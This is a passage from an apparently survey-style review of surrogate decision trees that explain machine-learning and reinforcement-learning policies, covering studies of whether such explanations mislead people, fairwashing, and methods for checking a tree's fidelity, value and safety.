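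The theorem covers randomness in which every move has the same chance of failing and leaving the agent where it is. If that chance is $p$, every route takes $1/(1-p)$ times as long on average, so the shortest route stays the shortest. The theorem doesn't cover sideways slips like those on the frozen lake, where the best route also depends on what lies beside it. It therefore doesn't conflict with Vos and Verwer's proof that no tree of depth 3 is optimal on the smallest lake.

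### Where black boxes have no equal

Mansour and colleagues name Go, chess, Atari games and protein folding as domains where people have found strong black-box models but no interpretable model that performs as well. They add that such a model may still exist.

Another approach is to make the neural network itself easier to follow. In 2019 Rudin described image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the head of a particular kind of bird, and add up the similarities. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A user can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine its answer. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and the matched pictures don't explain why it scores two heads as similar.

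In 2026, Billa and colleagues tested IGANN, an additive neural network, on tabular data. It leaves out most interactions between features so that people can read the effect of each one. It did worse than EBMs and symbolic regression on tasks that involved predicting a number, and was about level with most other methods on yes/no tasks. This result is respectable, but much simpler models also work on these datasets.

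No interpretable model equals large language models at writing, translation or programming. Rudin's explanation is that language is a problem without noise, but these models train on a problem that is noisy by Rudin's own definition, which is that the outcome is random given the input. They learn by predicting the next word, and most sentences can continue in several ways.

The amount of data probably matters as much as the noise. In Semenova and colleagues' analysis, noise harms generalisation less as the number of training cases grows. A hospital with 807 records can't tell a subtle pattern from chance, so it gains little from a complex model. A language model trains on so much text that it can learn subtle patterns despite the noise, and a model small enough for a person to read can't store them.

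## Are people misled by surrogate explanations?

A false explanation does harm only if someone believes it, and experiments can measure how readily people do. The best-known experiments concern models that predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Only a few researchers have shown people a tree fitted to a policy and tested what they learned from it.

### Law students and a biased bail model

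In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to mislead people. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted a model to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether the defendant had ever failed to appear in court.

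The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime and ignoring the two facts the students wanted it to use. One of its rules labelled Black men who didn't pay rent as risky. Because the model was a short set of rules, the researchers could show it to some of the students and find out what they thought of it when they knew how it worked. They also fitted three surrogates to the model's predictions, each using different features.

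In the main test, 41 students each saw either the model or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Fidelity on held-out defendants | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, past jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
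| Surrogate with past jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

About ten students saw each version, so 9.1% is one person, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be luck. The difference between 9.1% and 70% is less likely to be. If the counts were 1 of 11 and 7 of 10, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The students' reasons also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

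The instructions warned that the explanations showed only correlations, but most readers still concluded that a model described without race was acceptable. A surrogate can leave race out and still match the model because other features together largely reveal race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way if an acceptable feature and an objectionable one always go together, which was also the problem in the queue with the warning light.

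The surrogate that mentioned race led students to almost the same verdict as the model did, though its fidelity was only 0.7 points higher than that of the surrogate that misled the most people. The study therefore shows that an explainer can mislead people by choosing which features the surrogate uses, not that surrogates generally mislead. An honest analyst who believes that race has no place in bail decisions might delete that column before fitting the surrogate, and would get something much like the versions that most students trusted.

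The six students who weren't in the main test used software that let them ask for further explanations, such as how the predictions differ by race. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and such tools take some time to learn. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants trained for about ten minutes before they could query a simulated driver's behaviour.

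### Fairwashing

A company with an unfair model could automate this kind of deception. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the title term as promoting the false belief that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a company's decisions and demand an explanation. The company keeps its unfair model and gives them a surrogate that looks fair.

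Their measure of unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. If 60% of men and 40% of women get a loan, for example, it is 0.20. Their program, LaundryML, adapts the CORELS algorithm for rule lists and minimises

$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement with the model} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives an ordinary surrogate, and raising $\beta$ makes the surrogate look fairer but reduces its fidelity. After finding the best rule list, the program forbids one of its conditions and searches again. It repeats this until it has 50 lists, and the company can pick the most convenient one.

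The loss of fidelity can be small. Suppose the lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants and approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A surrogate that rejects five of the approved men and accepts five of the rejected women reduces the unfairness from 0.20 to 0.10 but still agrees with 190 of the 200 decisions. When the groups are equal in size, narrowing the gap by 10 percentage points requires changing only 5% of the decisions. Short rule lists will usually disagree with the model in other cases too, because they are short.

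Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on random forests. One forest predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, with an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. Among surrogates at most half as unfair, the best had an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. FairML, an auditing program that ranks features by their influence, placed gender second for the forest and last for the surrogate. On the Broward County data, where the forest predicted reoffending, its unfairness between racial groups was 0.17 and the surrogate's was 0.080, but the surrogate's fidelity was only 74.8%. It disagreed with the forest on about one decision in four, so a company would have trouble defending it as an explanation if anyone could check it.

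Explanations of single decisions are easier to fake, because they have to match only one output and look fair only among similar people. The researchers tested 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. With the highest setting of $\beta$, they found a rule list for each woman that gave the same answer as the model and had no measured unfairness among her nearest neighbours in the data.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the experiments to four datasets and to logistic regressions and decision trees. Logistic regressions that were at most half as unfair as the original models had fidelities above 81% on the Broward County data and at least 90% on the other three datasets. The result for one of those three, on credit card defaults, is weak because the original models' unfairness was only 0.02 or 0.03. The Broward County models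 started at 0.24 to 0.28, so halving their unfairness was a real change. The researchers expected a surrogate made for one group of complainants to fail on other people, but its fidelity was about the same for them. Its fidelity to different models trained for the same task was also about the same.

Neither paper tested human readers. Lakkaraju and Bastani's study suggests that people would often accept such surrogates, although its surrogates removed objectionable features instead of minimising a measure of unfairness. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes how a bank that favours one demographic group might tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, when belonging to the favoured group would also have done so. The applicant then has no reason to suspect discrimination and can't contest it.

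LaundryML needs only a list of cases and the model's answers, so someone could use it on the admit-or-reject decisions of a company's queueing policy. The surrogate would no longer be deceptive if a regulator made the company use it in place of the policy, because customers would then get the fairer decisions it shows.

### When people can see the real model

Showing people the actual model removes the risk of an unfaithful surrogate but doesn't guarantee that they will use the model well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) found this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but all participants saw the same apartments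 and, with one exception, the same predictions.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 more. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by adopting the model's price.

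The last apartment tested whether people could catch a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result, with all prices divided by ten in case New York's were confusing.

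The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and their last two experiments fit this explanation. In the first, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and those who saw the formula corrected the errors as well as the others did. In the second, with 800 people, the formula again made people worse at correcting errors, but a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference.

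These results are as relevant to inherently interpretable models as to surrogates, because people saw the model's actual formula. They don't show that seeing a model is generally bad for finding its faults. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the formula and noticed how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Studying a model at leisure to find its weaknesses is a different task from judging one apartment after another. The experiments also tested only one kind of model and included no experts, and the researchers say that decision trees might give different results.

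People's stated trust in a model is a poor predictor of how they use it. In the first experiment, participants reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they relied on both equally. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites another experiment in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

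### Predicting what a policy will do

*ReShap* reports a study in which 50 people read a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man, worked out which action it would choose in four game states, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The study's design provides little support for the paper's conclusion that its method preserves human comprehension and trust. Everyone saw the same tree, so there was no comparison group. Participants also had to predict the action of the tree, not of the network it imitates. Anyone who can follow a flow chart could do that without learning anything about the network.

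The features were unnamed numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen, so readers couldn't relate them to ghosts or pellets. The four questions also don't match the tree printed in the paper, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12 but the tree starts by testing feature 13. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* describes the same comprehension and trust tasks, so the participants may have read a tree from that earlier method.

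Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked the more useful question of whether an explanation helps people predict the original agent. Their system uses DAgger to fit a tree to an agent's recorded actions. It then converts the path of tests for the agent's current state, from the top of the tree to the leaf, into text, which a language model uses to write an explanation in ordinary English.

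The agents worked in a simulated search and rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the real reasons for each move. Twenty-nine university students watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the system's explanations as with none. For example, if students had been right half the time without an explanation, they would have been right about 80% of the time with one. They did about as well with the system's explanations as with a human expert's.

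Two simpler kinds of explanation worked much worse. One was the path of tests written out by a fixed template. The other came from a language model that saw examples of the agent's behaviour but no tree. The odds of a correct prediction were 18 times as high with the full system as with the template, and 14 times as high as with the examples. Together, these ratios suggest that people predicted worse with either simpler kind than with no explanation. The template's failure is more surprising, because it gave readers the tree's own tests. The language model in the full system seems to have helped by turning a list of conditions into a purpose, such as exploring unvisited rooms.

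Giving the language model the tree also made its explanations more accurate. The researchers examined moves that fit either of two strategies, searching every room first or clearing rubble as soon as it appears. For agents that searched first, explanations based on the tree named the right strategy in 90% of 20 cases. Without the tree, the language model got none of them right. It described the agents as clearing rubble, which was a plausible account of what a rescuer might be doing but false for these agents.

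Readers were bad at noticing such errors. When the students were asked to mark any false information or faulty logic, their marks had no significant relation to where the false statements were. They also liked explanations from the version without the tree about as much as the full system's, even though they predicted far worse with the treeless version's explanations. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent they had watched, but they had still rated it well because it could have been true of another agent.

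Another small study found a difference between what helps people and what they prefer. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about how a team of agents coordinates its tasks. They did better with a new kind of summary than with a more familiar display like a flow chart, but showed only a limited preference for the summary.

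Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not reflect how an agent decides, but argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful. That is reasonable when people use the explanation to predict the agent's next move, since the study tested this directly by having students make such predictions. The same argument would be weak in a dispute over discrimination, where people need to know which features the agent used.

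### One line of advice for a kitchen

A very incomplete account of a policy can still help people. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, built a game in which the player runs a virtual kitchen, assigning a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers as quickly as possible. The workers have different skills, so it is sometimes best to leave one idle until a suitable task comes up.

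The researchers computed the optimal policy, but didn't try to describe all of it. They looked for a single tip that would improve on what people already did. From records of earlier players, their algorithm picks the tip

$$\hat\rho = \arg\max_{\rho} \sum_{i,t} Q^*\bigl(s_{i,t},\, \rho(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})\bigr),$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the state that player $i$ faced at step $t$ and $a_{i,t}$ is what the player did. The tip $\rho$ replaces this action wherever it applies and otherwise leaves it alone. The sum approximates the gain from following the tip, by way of the performance difference lemma, as long as the tip doesn't greatly change which states players reach.

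For comparison, the researchers created a second tip by replacing $Q^*$ with a count of how often the optimal policy takes each action in each state. This tip copies the policy's common actions, whether or not they matter much. A third tip was the one earlier players recommended most often, and a control group got no tip.

In the harder version of the game, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef. The algorithm's tip was that the server should cook twice, which is counterintuitive because the server cooks slowly. In the last round, 19% of the people who saw this tip played optimally, compared with less than 1% in each of the other groups. The people who saw the tip finished in 37.1 steps on average, close to the optimum of 34. People without a tip needed all four rounds without the chef to reach the level that this group reached in the first of those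 rounds.

The tip that copied common actions was for the sous-chef to plate twice. It correctly describes the optimal policy, but people who saw it did worse than people who got no tip, so a true explanation offered in good faith can still make decisions worse. The researchers suggest that the tip drew attention to the end of the game, when little time could still be saved, and away from cooking, which was the bottleneck.

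Earlier players had recommended that the server cook once, which is better than never but not optimal. People liked this advice more than the algorithm's tip and followed it more often. Many players ignored the algorithm's tip at first, but the share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds as players tried it out. They also began making other moves from the optimal policy that no tip had mentioned, such as having the server chop once.

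Gains were smaller in an easier version with 1,317 players, where the chef was present throughout. In the last round, 35% of players given the algorithm's tip played optimally, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The experiments didn't compare tips with a full surrogate tree, so they can't show which would help more.

### People who run queues and wards

None of these experiments involved people who manage queues or ration ventilators. The kitchen game is a scheduling problem, but its players were online workers who could test a tip and see the result within minutes. A hospital manager who changes an admission rule may wait months to learn whether it worked, and many other things will have changed by then.

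Researchers who build trees for policies have mostly not tested whether the trees mislead people. Grand-Clément and colleagues judged their ventilator tree by simulated deaths, not by how well staff understood it. Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability, and say that controlled studies with users are still necessary.

Professionals might do better than the people in these experiments, because someone who knows a ward could notice that a rule makes no sense there. They might also do worse. The best tip in the kitchen game contradicted what players had just learned by playing, and an experienced manager would have more reason than they did to ignore such advice.

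## Can a bad surrogate tree be detected before anyone relies on it?

Readers are poor at noticing false explanations, so someone has to check a tree before readers see it. Critics add that a tree used to make decisions can lose performance without warning. How much warning an analyst can get depends on whether they can test the tree with a full model, only a simulator, or only records of past decisions.

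### Solving for the tree's value

When the Markov decision process is known, the analyst can calculate exactly what the tree would earn by solving the Bellman equation without its maximum. In matrix form, the equation is

$$(I - \gamma P_T)\,V^T = r_T,$$

where $r_T$ lists the expected immediate reward in each state under the tree's actions, $P_T$ is the table of transition probabilities under those actions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. There is exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1.

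Take the earlier queue, but with room for only two jobs. The optimal policy now admits a job whenever there is room. Suppose a surrogate tree admits one only when the system is empty. Its three equations are

$$\begin{aligned} V(0) &= 2.5 + 0.45\,V(0) + 0.45\,V(1) \\ V(1) &= -1 + 0.45\,V(0) + 0.45\,V(1) \\ V(2) &= -2 + 0.45\,V(1) + 0.45\,V(2). \end{aligned}$$

The 2.5 is the fee of 5 multiplied by the 0.5 chance of an arrival, and the 0.45 is that same chance multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9. Solving the equations gives values of 9.25, 5.75 and 1.07 for the tree, compared with optimal values of 10.47, 7.24 and 2.29. Starting from empty, following the tree loses 1.22, or about 12% of the optimal value.

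This tree agrees with the optimal policy in two states out of three, a fidelity of 67%. A tree that admits a job only when there is exactly one in the system has the same fidelity, but if the system starts empty, that tree never admits a job and earns nothing. Solving the equations shows this difference between the trees.

Solving the equations directly is slow when there are many states, but an analyst can instead substitute estimated values into them repeatedly, as in value iteration but without maximizing over actions. Only the states reachable by following the tree matter, which here means two of the three.

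If the optimal values take too much computation to find, the analyst can still bound the loss using the tree's own values. For each state, the analyst calculates the gain from taking the best action once and following the tree afterwards. If no state's gain exceeds $\delta$, the loss is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the small queue, the largest gain is 0.39, from admitting a second job, so the loss is at most 3.9. This bound is three times the true loss, but it is large enough for the analyst to suspect a problem with the tree.

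### Running the tree in a simulator

If the transition probabilities are only implicit in a simulation program, the analyst can let the tree make the decisions in many runs, average the results, and compute a confidence interval. In the small queue, the discounted reward of one run has a standard deviation of 2.8, so 100 runs give a 95% interval of about ±0.55. That is narrow enough to reveal a loss of 1.22 against a known optimum. The faulty tree for the five-state queue loses only 0.27, and narrowing the interval to ±0.27 would take about 700 runs. Running the tree and the original policy on the same random arrivals usually helps, because good or bad luck then affects both.

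Rare failures take far more runs to detect. If a tree gets through $n$ runs without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, so showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs with no failures. These also have to be runs that were not used to fit the tree. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) notes that fitting a policy and evaluating it on the same sample makes the policy look better than it is.

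### Estimating from past records

A hospital can't try out a tree on patients just to see what happens. It may have only records of what its clinicians did. Estimating one policy's value from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation, and a common method weights each patient's record by

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, and $\mu$ is the probability that clinicians would. A tree always picks one treatment, so $\pi$ is either 1 or 0. A record therefore counts only if the clinicians' choices matched the tree's at every decision.

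If clinicians choose the tree's treatment half of the time, only about one record in 1,024 still counts after ten decisions, so an estimate from 1,000 patients rests on about one of them. If they agree with the tree 90% of the time, about 350 patients remain. Analysts summarise this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is each record's weight. They can compute it before looking at outcomes, and *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* supports using it to rank estimates by risk in advance.

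Sometimes the clinicians never chose the action the tree recommends. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that the weighting method is then biased, because the data contain nothing about that action. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore had to assume a death rate for the patients their ventilator tree would exclude.

Other methods fill the gap with a fitted model of outcomes. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson et al., 2025) points out that these methods have to extrapolate when the new policy differs from past practice. The weighting method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look frail but don't record frailty, the drug will appear harmful.

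*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) measured the effect of missing data by mixing records from the policy under test with records from a very different one. Most methods performed worse as the share of relevant records fell. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating a given policy requires less data than finding the best one, because only data along the path that the policy takes is needed. It suggests using the interval for the policy's value to decide whether to deploy it. A narrow interval above the value of current practice favours deployment, while a wide one means that there isn't enough data to decide.

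Matsson and colleagues build trees that can pass such a check. They fit a tree to clinicians' own choices and recommend the most common treatment in each leaf, or the one with the best results among the few most common. In rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, they estimate that such policies do better on average than current practice. Their estimates for policies from reinforcement learning varied too much to be of much use. However, a tree built this way can't recommend a treatment that hardly anyone has tried.

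### Which leaves to trust

Other checks treat the tree as a description. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a program that answers questions about a decision, such as what would have to be different to change the result. When the tree is a surrogate, they interpret the confidence at each leaf as its fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box gives the same output.

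Printing each leaf's fidelity, the share of its states where the tree agrees with the policy, is easy and can change how people read the tree. Suppose one leaf covers 900 states and is always right, while another covers 100 and is right in 55. Overall fidelity is 95.5%, but it is only 55% for cases in the second leaf. A question about what would change the decision depends on two leaves, so both need to be reliable. The analyst should also measure fidelity on fresh states, because CART chose the leaves to be uniform on the states used to build the tree.

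*Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) found a similar weakness in simplified models fitted to neural networks. If the simplified model's score for each action is within $e$ of the network's, and its top action leads by more than $2e$, the network must choose the same action. On one task, 95.5% of inputs met this condition, and the two models agreed on all of them. They agreed on only 82.6% of the remaining inputs, even though their overall agreement was 99.2%.

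A leaf's fidelity is still an average, so it can be high even when the tree makes a fatal error in one state, such as the bend in the corridor. VIPER weights each state by how much reward a wrong action would lose, but this doesn't help in the corridor, where a wrong action in any cell ends the run and so every cell gets the same weight. The analyst should instead use the performance difference lemma to add up the reward lost to the tree's errors.

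In a solved problem, the analyst can also list every state where the tree and the policy differ, with the largest losses first. For the three-state queue and the tree that admits only when empty, the only entry is the state with one job in the system. Under the tree, the queue makes 4.5 discounted visits to that state and loses 0.27 on each, which accounts for the whole loss of 1.22.

If there are too many states to list, a solver can search for one where the tree and the policy disagree. This can be slow. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether one tree matches a collection of trees everywhere is NP-hard. But the search can find disagreements that a sample misses. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a short program for choosing quotation marks matched the original on every example in a finite dataset,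 but a solver then found a case where the program produced a double quote and the original produced a single one.

### Tests outside the fitted data

All these scores depend on which states the analyst tests. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match brackets and then simplified the models' internal representations. One simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Someone who studied only that version would have underestimated the original. Another simplified version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so studying it alone would have led to an overestimate.

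Later studies found similar gaps in larger models. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined simplified components fitted to two language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The components' errors were smallest on text from a different period and larger on text from a different subject area or adversarial text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used formal verification to bound such errors in GPT-2 on adversarial inputs and found that they grow in the later layers.

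The nearest case to a surrogate tree is in *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), which fits a linear surrogate to a network that predicts Californian house prices. Both models were trained only on the middle 80% of homes by local income. The surrogate explained about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions for this middle group and for the top tenth, but only 29% for the bottom tenth. Fidelity was also a poor guide to accuracy, because it was about the same in the middle group and the top tenth, yet the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle group and better in the top tenth.

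None of these experiments involved a tree fitted to a policy, but the same kind of test is easy to run on one. An analyst who fits a tree to ordinary days at a call centre can test it on states from a surge. In the queue with the warning light, the analyst can disable the light. If the model has been solved, every state is already available, so the analyst can instead change the arrival rate or the fee, solve the model again and check whether the tree matches the new optimal policy.

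### What a proof about a tree covers

A proof can rule out failure, which no sample of runs can do. A tree takes the same action everywhere in a leaf, so if the system is simple, a formula can describe what happens next from any state in that leaf. For the simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues combined these formulas and used a solver to search for a starting position with the ball in the upper half of the screen from which the paddle fails to return it within 40 steps. If the solver shows that no such position exists, the tree never loses.

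Trees are much faster to check than networks. In the full Atari game, Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state could change before the controller's action changed. The tree took under three seconds per state. For a network playing the same game, the check took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and was unfinished after an hour on a fifth. Researchers have since developed many ways to verify networks directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes solvers that return a failure case, a guarantee, or a list of unsafe regions.

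A proof about a surrogate tree applies only to the tree. The original network didn't share the Pong tree's failure, but Bastani and colleagues say they had no way of knowing whether the network had other failures.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to carry guarantees over from trees to the networks that steer a team of drones. The drones search a grid for targets and send each other messages. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9%, and a model-checking program calculated that five drones using them would collide in 0.3% of runs, below the 1% limit.

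Farooq and Iqbal also prove that the networks' collision rate is at most the trees' rate plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this bound is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the bound below the 1% limit, fidelity would have to be above 99.996%.

They therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. Drones flown by the networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, close to the trees' figure, and found all the targets in 48.2%, against 43.8% for the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements between the networks and the trees occurred when drones were close together, which helps to explain why the collision rates were similar. But the evidence that the networks are safe comes from these simulations, and the calculation for the trees adds little to it. Operators who flew the drones with the trees could rely on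 the calculation more directly, though it uses estimates of how neighbouring drones behave and assumes random starting positions.

### Using surrogate rules to find faults in the original

A disagreement can also reveal a mistake by the original policy. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, extract rules from a trained network and extend them by symmetry. For example, a network that has learned to move north towards food in Pac-Man should also move south towards food when the situation is flipped. They then force the network to follow the extended rule. If its score rises, the network had failed to learn the general rule. They found weaknesses this way in all 11 environments they tried.

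*ORCAID* adapts the method to continuous forces. One surrogate for a simulated swimming robot has a single slanted split, which roughly separates the power stroke from the recovery. The researchers mirrored the power stroke's condition by reversing the sign of one joint's angle, then made the network use the power stroke's formula in the mirrored region too. They compared dozens of such changes with the unmodified network over hundreds of runs each, using a statistical test that corrects for the number of changes tried.

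These searches found an improvement 92% of the time for a hopping robot, 61% for the swimmer and 14% for half-cheetah, but never for a robot arm reaching for a target. The gains were small, at most 4.2% for the swimmer and 2.9% for half-cheetah. Rules from ordinary decision trees did nearly as well on the hopping robot and the swimmer, and succeeded more often on half-cheetah (19%), so the testing procedure seems to matter more than the type of surrogate.

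This works even if the surrogate is unfaithful, because the evidence is the rise in the original policy's reward. A tree with one split was often enough, though it describes a swimming policy only crudely. However, someone has to know the system's symmetries, and a failed search doesn't show that a policy is sound.

The method can't improve a policy that is already optimal, so *ORCAID* leaves out two tasks. If an override raises the reward of an exactly optimal policy on the real system, the model that produced the policy is wrong.

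### When the model is wrong

Suppose an analyst assumes that a job arrival and a job completion are equally likely at each step of the three-state queue, and calculates that, from an empty start, the optimal policy earns 10.47 and the tree earns 9.25. If a job actually arrives in 70% of steps and the server finishes one in only 30%, the "optimal" policy earns 5.89 and the tree earns 6.65, so the calculation ranked the two policies in the wrong order even though it was exact for the assumed probabilities.

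Measuring fidelity wouldn't reveal a false assumption in the model, since a perfect copy of the resulting policy scores 100%. Weighting disagreements by cost would repeat the mistake, because the costs come from the same model. Proofs depend on the model too. Bastani and colleagues' proof assumed that the ball bounces perfectly and never moves too slowly up or down the screen. A simulator can expose some errors but usually shares others. Sanabria used one to test the fluid approximation for the language-model servers, but it used the same assumed retry rates as the fluid model.

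Records of the real system can show that a model is wrong. Under the model's optimal policy, the three-state queue would be full a third of the time if arrivals and completions were equally likely, but at the true rates it is full 62% of the time. A few days of logs would show the difference. Off-policy estimates also use real outcomes, but they are least reliable where the tree departs from past practice, which is where a mistaken model could do the most harm. A small trial can supply the missing data if the risk is acceptable.

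A wrong reward is harder to find, because you can't tell from a log of queue lengths that the penalty for a waiting job should be 2 instead of 1. Someone who knows the system has to notice that the policy behaves oddly. Matsson and colleagues describe a network for treating sepsis that recommended lower doses of blood-pressure drugs for severely ill patients than clinicians gave, and nobody could easily tell why. A readable tree might help a doctor see which patients the recommendation covers and ask whether the data, the reward or current practice is at fault. But the doctor would first need to know that the recommendation came from the policy and not from an error in the tree.
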